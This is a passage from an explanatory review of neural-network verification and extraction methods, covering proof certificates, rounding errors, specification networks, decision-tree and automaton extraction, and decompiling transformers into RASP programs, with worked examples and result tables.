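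A proof that a separate, simpler program can check would remove the need to trust the verifier. A counterexample can be checked by running the network, but checking that none exists requires a record of the whole argument. Marabou can produce this record as a tree with a branch for each case. For the small network, the tree has two branches. The first assumes x₁ ≥ x₂ and y > 1. A checker only has to confirm that y = x₁ − x₂ in this case, and that x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 rule out y > 1.

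For large networks, the tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. Recording it takes a lot of memory and requires the verifier to switch off some of its shortcuts. Elboher and colleagues propose first shrinking the network by merging units whose outputs have similar bounds and replacing the lost detail with an interval wide enough to cover the error. The proof would then show both that the requirement holds for the smaller network and that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. They have not yet implemented or tested the idea. The competition does not require proofs of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal.

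Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a requirement that the sum be at most 0.3 fails on the machine even though it is mathematically true. The result can also vary slightly with the processor or the order of the additions.

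The competition organisers dealt with this by running every counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the input was within the permitted region but the output violated the requirement only with an allowance of up to 0.0001, they gave the tool its points but did not count the result against tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the software. PyRAT's makers say that its calculations on ordinary processors allow for rounding errors. With other tools, engineers can leave a safety margin, for instance by proving that an output stays below 0.99 when the real limit is 1.

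### Requirements about pedestrians and stop signs

The requirement must also be a constraint on the network's inputs and outputs, a limit that better tools will not remove. This is easy in ACAS Xu, because the inputs are already quantities that engineers care about, such as distance. A camera, however, supplies only the brightness of each pixel. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears. Stop signs, like pedestrians, are extremely hard to define in pixels because they vary in position, shape, angle and colour. Yet *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time.

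A robustness requirement avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled and requiring only that the label stay the same when pixel brightnesses change slightly. But limiting brightness changes is a poor way to capture which pictures still show a pedestrian. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the outline of a dark coat may change by half the brightness range. A proof that allows changes of only 1/255 does not cover the new picture.

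The sentence classifiers in the competition have a similar gap. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took each such question, produced variants with typing errors and different wording, and used a language model to turn them all into points in a 30-dimensional space. The classifier must give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these points. This box may leave out other ways of asking the question and may include points that don't correspond to any sentence. The verifier found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes from this and a second, medical classifier, but this does not show how many real questions the classifiers would get wrong. A robustness check on a classifier of moral judgements would have the same limitation.

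### Using a second network to define the concept

Xie and colleagues suggest training a second network to stand for the concept. If f is the network that steers the car and g is a network that detects stop signs, the requirement becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network and the approach neuro-symbolic verification. Both networks are formulas, so a solver can combine them and search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". They adapted Marabou to do this without substantial changes to its core.

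The same method can exclude meaningless counterexamples. A solver that searches all possible images often returns one that looks like static, which no camera would record. Xie and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical images and does badly on unusual ones. The requirement then applies only to images the autoencoder reproduces well.

The researchers tested the approach on 2,200 problems about handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One requirement was that whenever g detects a certain digit or sign, f classifies the image the same way. For the traffic signs, the solver proved this for every network. For the digits, it timed out once and otherwise found counterexamples. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 35 units each, and the researchers had reduced the traffic sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. They think the low resolution may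 explain why the traffic sign proofs succeeded.

Some competition problems now include a second network. In one set, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. An image generator placed in front of it produces those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The inputs to the combined network are therefore quantities that engineers can reason about. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in this set, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include wet tarmac or low sun. The new version of the competition's specification language also allows requirements about several networks at once.

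None of these proofs shows that the second network has learned the right concept. If g misses stop signs covered in snow, the requirement places no restriction on f when one appears. If g always outputs "no", every steering network satisfies the requirement, including one that never brakes. A counterexample may also be an image that g wrongly classifies as a stop sign. The proof shows only that f brakes whenever g detects a sign, so people must still validate g by other means.

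Xie and colleagues accept that the approach depends on adequate specification networks. They recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. Regulators or certification bodies could also supply reference networks. Two independently trained networks could still both miss the same snow-covered sign if their training photographs all came from sunny countries.

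Zheng, Neider and colleagues still say that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments. They want a component that reports a pedestrian to include its evidence, its degree of certainty, where and for how long the report is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. The component should also be able to report that the answer is unknown. The rest of the system could then respond cautiously to a doubtful report, but this information would not prove that the report is true.

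For an ethical requirement, the second network would have to recognise something like harm or deception. A solver could then prove that a machine never chooses an action that the second network classifies as harmful, but the machine could still choose a harmful action that the network misclassified.

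## Extracting rules, trees and automata from a network's behaviour

Extraction derives a symbolic model from a network, such as a rule set or an automaton, which ordinary verification tools can handle. By contrast, a solver that works from the weights proves something about the network itself. Many extraction methods treat the network as an oracle, running it on chosen inputs and fitting a symbolic model to the outputs. Others use the network's internal computation. The usual measure of success for both is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the network.

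### Decision trees from the 1990s

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests that ends in an answer. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds such a tree from a trained network. Programs that learn trees directly from data choose the lowest tests using only a few examples, because every test divides the data further. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests above a given point and run the network on them, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. A test may take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree small.

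To decide where to add the next test, TREPAN gives each endpoint n of the tree a score:

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that reach endpoint n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. The algorithm expands the endpoint with the highest score.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and identifying US Congress members' parties from their votes. The trees had about 9 to 12 tests on average and a fidelity of 85.7% to 95.9%. They were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

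The score favours common cases. If one input in a thousand reaches an endpoint, the score there can't exceed 0.001, even if the tree gets all of those inputs wrong. TREPAN may then hit its size limit, 15 tests in these experiments, without correcting them, so a tree with high fidelity can still be wrong about every rare emergency.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Trees suit inputs of a fixed size. For networks that read sequences, researchers usually extract a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a string letter by letter, changes state according to each letter, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise.

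*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns such an automaton from a "teacher". The teacher must answer membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is incorrect, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

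Suppose the language is the set of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. *DFA learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, calls the strings that lead to the automaton's states "access words" and the endings that distinguish those states "test words". L* starts with the empty string as its only access word and its only test word.

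L* first queries the empty string and its two one-letter extensions, "a" and "b". The answer is yes for the empty string, because zero is an even number of a's, no for "a" and yes for "b". The table is closed if every extension has the same row of answers as some access word. This table is not closed, because the answer is no for "a" and yes for the only access word, the empty string. L* therefore makes "a" an access word and queries its extensions, "aa" and "ab".

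| String | In the language? | Role in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | state 1, where the automaton starts |
| a | no | state 2, reached from state 1 by reading a |
| b | yes | reading b in state 1 leads back to state 1 |
| aa | yes | reading a in state 2 leads to state 1 |
| ab | no | reading b in state 2 leads back to state 2 |

Every extension now matches an access word, so the table is closed. It must also be consistent, which means that access words with the same row still have the same row after the same letter is added to each. The two access words here have different rows, so the table is consistent. L* proposes a two-state automaton in which only state 1 accepts, and the teacher confirms that it is correct. In total, L* used five membership queries and one equivalence query.

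When its first proposal is wrong, L* uses a counterexample to correct it. If the number of a's had to be divisible by three, "a", "aa" and "ab" would all get the answer no, and L* would again propose two states. The teacher could return "aaa", which belongs to the language but which the proposed automaton rejects. L* would then add "a" as a test word. This separates "a" from "aa", because adding another a to them gives "aa", which is outside the language, and "aaa", which is in it. The next proposal would have the required three states.

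Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of examples is NP-hard. With a teacher that answers queries, L* finds it in time polynomial in the number of states.

The finished automaton is easy to verify. In the two-state example, reading b never changes the state, which proves that inserting b's anywhere in a string of any length never changes the answer.

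### A recurrent network as the teacher

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information about earlier items in a list of numbers called its hidden state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used such a network as the teacher for L*. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. Answering an equivalence query exactly would require comparing the network and the automaton on infinitely many strings, so they approximate the answer.

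To find counterexamples, the method divides the network's possible hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. One sample hidden state from each region determines where this automaton goes next. The method then explores this automaton and the one proposed by L* side by side, starting with the shortest strings. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, that string is returned as a counterexample.

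The program may also find two strings that lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* proposes an automaton with no redundant states, so some ending must produce different answers from those two states. The program adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree on either extended string, L* receives that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

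Every counterexample is real, because the program has checked it on the network. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the network and the automaton may still differ even when the search finds no more counterexamples.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, small languages used as a benchmark, in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on random languages with a three-letter alphabet that required ten-state automata. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on about 99.9% of random strings 1,000 letters long. An older method, which divides the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and still covered almost none of the long strings.

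Extraction also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The program found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign, and took less than four seconds to find each one. Random sampling for up to 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

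Yet Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable automaton for the email network. After 178 seconds, L* produced one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. The method showed that the network was wrong but did not produce a model that could be verified in its place.

### Languages and alphabets that cause trouble

L* assumes that the language is regular. The language of balanced brackets is not, because recognizing it requires counting the open brackets, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't count without limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on this language, using about 44,600 strings each. Every automaton L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nested brackets, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The extracted automata reached depth 8, compared with 2 and 3 when random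 sampling supplied the counterexamples. For one network, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

Large alphabets are another problem, since the table needs a row for every combination of state and letter. Ten states and 28 letters require 280 rows. Ten states would require 500,000 rows if the letters were the 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) in a language model's vocabulary.

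*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles infinite alphabets by labelling transitions with intervals of numbers. The method works from recorded runs of the network and doesn't use L*. It builds a tree of the recorded sequences, then merges nodes for which the network's hidden states are similar. Slimi and colleagues adapted the seven Tomita languages to sequences of decimal numbers, and extracted automata of one to four states with 100% fidelity on their tests.

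Each of these languages depends only on whether a number lies between 0 and 10 or between −10 and 0, so the researchers knew where the intervals should begin and end. For a network trained on sensor readings, they would have to find suitable intervals. Slimi and colleagues say their method can't represent the network faithfully if the intervals are too coarse.

### Automata from transformers

Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one item to the next, so in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), Zhang, Wei and Sun train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extract an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene consider the recurrent network unnecessary. They use the transformer's internal values just before its output as the state, and extract Moore machines, which are automata that attach an output to every state.

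They trained 21 small single-layer transformers, three for each of seven regular languages. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. For 19 of the transformers, the method recovered exactly the machine that the transformer was supposed to learn, usually in a fraction of a second.

This apparent success was misleading for one language, Parity, which consists of strings of zeros and ones with an odd number of ones. Its machine has the same two-state structure as the L* example. Adriaensen and Maene recovered this machine from two of the three transformers, although none of the transformers had learned to handle long strings. At the last ten positions of the test strings, the transformers were right 46% of the time and the extracted machines agreed with them 50% of the time on average, about as well as guessing would do. The search had probably stopped after checking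 short strings, on which the transformers were correct. Anyone who looked only at the two-state machine would wrongly conclude that the network could count ones in strings of any length.

Extraction can also show that a transformer has learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings of all ones. These transformers were wrong essentially every time on the final positions of the test strings. The extracted machines matched their outputs perfectly and lacked the state that should represent a string that contains anything other than ones.

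Language models output probabilities, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a weighted automaton, which has a number on each transition and calculates a number for each string. Their method joins every pair of strings up to a chosen length end to end, enters the model's output for each joined string in a matrix, and then compresses the matrix. If the matrix has rank r, meaning that r of its rows are enough to generate all the others, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly up to that length.

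The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the strings. With 50,000 tokens and strings of up to three tokens, the matrix would have about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real transformers, and they expect any similar approach to face the same conflict between accuracy and computation. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) report rapid progress in understanding what transformers can compute in principle, but list open problems involving verification.

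A more practical approach is to model only the sequence of steps a language model takes as an agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a program that takes milliseconds to extract small automata from records of these steps. The automata help predict an agent's next step and stop runs that are likely to fail. The program uses only positive examples, so an agent may still take a step that is missing from its automaton.

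### Copying a policy into a tree

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, which selects an action for each state of the surroundings. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a trained network's policy into a decision tree. It works as follows:

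1. Run the network's policy, record the states it reaches and the actions it selects, and fit a tree to these examples.
2. Run the tree's policy, and record which action the network would have selected in each state that the tree reaches.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and fit a new tree, giving more weight to states where a mistake is costly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that performs best.

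The second step matters because a tree that makes a mistake may reach states in which the network never finds itself. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER already did this. VIPER adds the weights, which it calculates for each state s as:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards. V(s) is the same total when the network also selects the first action. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. If a ball is about to pass the paddle, the best action might be worth 10 and the worst 0, which gives a weight of 10. If the ball is far away, the best action might still be worth 10 and the worst 9.5, which gives a weight of 0.5. VIPER would draw the first state 20 times as often as the second when it selects examples for the next tree.

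Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that a policy can agree with the network far more often than another policy does and still perform much worse. Under the network's policy, the agent walks left to a door and goes through it to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, but the agent walks past the door and gets nothing. If the agent always goes right instead, it collects a slightly smaller reward at the other end, even though this policy disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

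However, the weights depend entirely on the reward. If the reward counts parcels delivered and ignores injuries, a state where one action would injure someone may get almost no weight. The tree could then be wrong in ethically serious situations even if it earned as much reward as the network.

### What VIPER's trees could do

This table shows the smallest trees with a perfect score for cart-pole and Atari Pong, and the trees that Bastani and colleagues report for the other two tasks. Node counts include both tests and endpoints.

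| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten time steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the paddle never misses the ball |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | small changes to five chosen states don't change the action |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

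For Atari Pong, a tree with 31 nodes earned a reward of 0, meaning it scored as many points as its opponent. A tree needed 127 nodes to reach 20 and 769, about six times as many, to reach the maximum of 21. DAGGER, which does not use the weights, needed 3,459 nodes to reach 20 and 7,967 to reach 21.

Smaller trees were also quicker to check. Calculating how far a state of Atari Pong could change without affecting the action took less than 3 seconds for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAGGER's 7,967-node tree. On a separately trained network, the solver Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

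In a simplified version of Pong where a wall replaces the opponent, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it should return within 40 steps. They wrote the tree's tests and the ball's movement as linear constraints and had the solver Z3 search for a starting position from which the ball would not return.

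The tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

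The network did not make this mistake, so VIPER had introduced it while copying the policy. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Such faults don't matter if the tree controls the paddle, because the proof then covers the policy in use.

The cart-pole results depend on more assumptions. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the pole's movement. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole return to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, though both earned perfect rewards. The researchers extracted another three-node tree from a conventional controller and proved it stable for small disturbances, again using approximate physics.

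### Smaller trees and larger systems

Trees that a computer can verify may still be too large for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for producing trees with so many nodes that nobody can work through their decisions by hand. This would make ethical rules difficult to validate, because people could not judge whether the tree reflected what they wanted.

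Simply limiting the size of the copy can hurt performance. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), when a small tree imitates a complex policy, its few tests may be poorly chosen. Methods that search directly for a good small tree can do significantly better than VIPER. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, which instead uses a mixture of trees, achieves higher fidelity and reward than VIPER.

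Researchers have also extracted programs. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (2018) describes how a method called PIRL searches a restricted language for programs that imitate the network and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed PIRL's programs even on cart-pole. Later research has concentrated on verifying larger tree policies. *VESPA* (2026) cites separate methods for trees that act in continuous time and for policies made of many trees.

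*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applied extraction to groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. Agreement rose to 97.9% when the trees used 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours within range. These trees had about 1,800 tests per drone, or 4,200 when deeper trees were allowed. Over a run of 200 decisions, a drone would still differ from its tree about four times on average.

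Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Of 18 properties, 16 held, including all five safety properties. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Unlike the paddle in Pong, these drones would fly with the original networks, so the result must hold for the networks as well as the trees. The researchers used simulations to support that claim.

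The model checker could not handle all the drones together, so Farooq and Iqbal analysed them in pairs and estimated the behaviour of the other drones from 1,000 recorded runs. The probability of any collision can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for all pairs. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the sum was 0.41%. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a probability of 0.03% per pair would give a sum of 1.35%, which is above the limit even though each pair is safe by itself.

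Errors in the estimates add up too. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, which comes to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. They state that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but the possible error alone exceeds that limit.

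## Extracting programs from a network's internal computation

A tree or automaton fitted to a network's outputs can match the network on every tested input and still be wrong about the rest. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. It may have memorised all 10,000 sums, or it may add digit by digit and carry. Testing it on two-digit numbers can't show which method it uses, but only the second also works for longer numbers. The two methods differ in the network's weights and in its activations, which are the numbers its units output while processing an input.

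Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it uses. They often look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that can perform one task without the rest of the network. A program is more general than a circuit. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a circuit usually fits only inputs of a particular length and form. For example, a circuit for copying a list needs connections to every position where the next item might be, while a program needs only one instruction to look the item up, however long the list is.

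### From a recurrent network to Python

MIPS, short for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis", is an early method for turning a recurrent network into a Python program automatically. Michaud and colleagues, who introduced it in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), wanted to convert networks into programs that people could formally verify. Their networks have two parts, f and g. At each step i, f computes a new hidden state h from the previous one and the current input x, and g computes the output y from the hidden state:

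hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS first searches for a very small network that answers every example in a test batch correctly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the function the network computes, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The next step, the integer autoencoder, looks for integers that the hidden states encode. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 1.5n + 0.2, where n is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS replaces the values with these integers. If the hidden states form two, four or eight tight clusters, MIPS represents them with one, two or three bits, respectively.

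The network is now a finite state machine, and lookup tables describe how it moves from state to state. Symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits a set of values, replaces these tables with formulas. MIPS then inserts the formulas into a Python program that loops over the input.

For a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits. One was the latest digit of the sum and the other was the carry. If x and y are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted formulas are:

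- new digit = 1 if an odd number of carry, x and y are 1, otherwise 0
- new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program adds the digits from right to left. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry of 1. The digits 1 and 0 with this carry give 0 and another carry, and the last two zeros with that carry give 1. The result is 100, or 4. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS recovered it without being given any code for addition.

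Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly. A computer could also have checked this by trying all of the roughly one million pairs, so a proof for numbers of any length would have shown more.

### Where MIPS failed

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but the extraction failed. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Opening the AI black box* (2024), gives the result for every task. This table groups some of the tasks.

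| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total, keeping only the remainder after division | by 3 | by 4 to 8 |
| Sum of all numbers so far, or of the last 2 to 7 | all seven | none |
| Recalling the current number or one up to 5 steps back | all six | none |
| Smallest, largest or most frequent number so far | none | all five |
| Binary division by 3, 5 or 7 | none | all three |

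Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. The first is noise, which can put the wrong integer in a few entries of the lookup table even when the hidden states lie almost on a regular grid. No simple formula then fits the whole table, though a person might still recognise the pattern. This failure occurred when the task was to subtract the absolute value of one number from that of another.

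The second cause is that some networks compute with continuous values. The networks that found the most frequent number did this, so their hidden states did not encode whole numbers for MIPS to find. The researchers do not assign a cause to each of the 30 failures, but they report that MIPS came close to succeeding in many of them.

The networks were tiny. In the tasks that MIPS solved, no hidden state contained more than seven numbers. The network with the largest hidden state, 81 numbers, converted a row of grey pixels to black and white, and MIPS failed on that network.

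For comparison, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to write programs from examples. It solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Such programs can also be verified, but they would not show how a network does the task, because the language model had no access to the network.

### A programming language for transformers

The original version of MIPS cannot handle transformers, which rely on attention to let each position in the input collect information from other positions. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, published RASP, a programming language whose instructions resemble the operations of a transformer.

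Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP. Programs start with two variables, one recording the token at each position and the other recording the position's number. They create further variables with four kinds of instruction:

- Select gives a score to each pair of positions. For a position i and an earlier position s, the score is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a matrix. If A is the identity matrix and both variables are the tokens, the score is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.
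- Aggregate converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then calculates a weighted average of a variable over the current position and all earlier ones.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately. It corresponds to the small feed-forward network in each layer of a transformer.
- Project converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The researchers trained one transformer on strings of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At most four brackets could be open at once. After each symbol, the transformer had to output everything that could legally come next. The extracted program has four lines, given here with clearer variable names:

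```
1. shares  = aggregate(token)
2. allowed = element_wise(shares)
3. scores  = project(allowed)
4. output  = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 has no selector, so it gives all positions equal weight and calculates the shares of a's, b's and start markers among the symbols so far. Every string has exactly one start marker. After "aab", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

Line 2 compares the shares. Another "a" is allowed if the share of a's minus the share of b's is below a limit of four times the share of the start marker. After "aab", the difference is 1/4 and the limit is 4/4, so another "a" is allowed. After "aaaa", both are 4/5, so it is not. A "b" is allowed if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if there are equal numbers of each. Line 3 outputs the results as scores, and line 4 converts each score into a number between 0 and 1.

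The start marker makes the rule work for strings of different lengths. One open bracket among four symbols gives the same average as ten among forty, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the average with the marker's share of the string recovers the count.

However, people supplied much of this explanation. The function in line 2 is still learned, and Huang and colleagues illustrate its rule with eleven sample inputs. The rule would never make a mistake, but the transformer was wrong on 1.7% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols. A verifier that replaced the learned function with the readable rule would therefore check something slightly different from the transformer.

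### An exact translation with 16 million lines

The method starts by translating a transformer into a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input. Huang and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, such a program exists for any transformer built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they show how to construct it from the transformer's weights.

The assumption concerns layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position. It subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, which differs from one input to another. The theorem requires that dividing by a constant instead would leave the transformer's output unchanged:

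(x − mean) / spread × γ + β becomes (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here γ, γ′ and β are fixed numbers. Because the divisor is constant, each contribution to a position's numbers can be traced separately through the network, and each path gets its own variable. In a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. This takes four select instructions, and the complete program has 13 lines.

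Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths. With four heads per layer and each element-wise operation split into separate functions of one variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Select instructions compare variables in pairs, so the number of these instructions grows with the square of the number of variables. One layer gives a program of 56 lines, and four layers give one of 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, the size of the smallest GPT-2, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

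To shorten the program, the researchers replace a variable or selector in the network with a constant and remove it if the output hardly changes. In practice, they attach an adjustable gate to each part and train all the gates together, with a penalty for every part that remains. They begin with groups of lines so that they never have to write out the full program. For finding the most frequent token in a string, this reduced both the 56 lines and the 16 million lines to the same three, which calculate each token's share and pick the largest.

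The last step replaces learned matrices and functions with primitives from a library. One primitive selects the previous position, another selects positions with a matching token, and a third turns the largest entry of a list into 1 and the rest into 0. If no primitive fits, the method looks for a matrix with few entries, all whole numbers.

The program for copying a list that has no repeated items could be written entirely with primitives. It first labels each position with the token before it. To continue a copy, it finds the position whose label matches the token it has just written, and outputs the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it finds the 6, which is labelled 23. Researchers had already observed this mechanism in language models and named it an induction head.

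### Success by task

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the transformer's complete output on at least 90% of inputs. They chose, for each task, the transformer that coped best with long inputs:

- Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks had a transformer that generalised to longer inputs, and extraction succeeded for all eight. It failed for the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.
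- Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a transformer that generalised, and extraction succeeded for nine of these. It failed for the three languages whose transformers did not generalise.

Extraction failed on five formal languages despite good generalisation. These languages were not especially complicated. One consists of strings that never contain three zeros in a row, and another repeats "abab". A small automaton can recognise either. The transformers for these languages depended on the varying divisor in layer normalisation, so the assumption behind the translation did not hold. The method worked for brackets nested up to depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3.

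The researchers also trained ten transformers per task that differed only in their random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. In this table, a transformer counts as generalising if it was right on more than 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols.

| Task | Generalised, out of 10 | Program extracted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent token | 10 | 10 |
| Find the more frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 |
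| Do the same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Sort a list | 10 | 10 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copy a list without repeated items | 7 | 7 |
| Copy such a list backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Copy a list without repeated pairs of neighbours | 10 | 7 |

These results weaken the link between generalisation and extraction. At least three transformers yielded a program but did not generalise, and three generalised but did not yield a program. A failed extraction is therefore only a rough sign that a network may fail on new inputs.

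Transformers that differed internally, however, often yielded the same program. The ten that found the most frequent token had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten yielded the same program because a D-RASP program does not record which layer or head performs each operation.

Huang and colleagues expect transformers that generalise poorly to rely on tangled shortcuts, for which no short program exists, so they do not regard the failures on these networks as a fault of the method. They tested this on six transformers that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor beyond 100. When they required the program to match only on the shorter inputs, extraction succeeded for three and failed completely for the other three. So this method may find no short program even in a network that gives almost perfect answers on those inputs. This is a serious drawback for verification,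 because networks that rely on shortcuts are among those that most need checking.

### Training networks with small circuits

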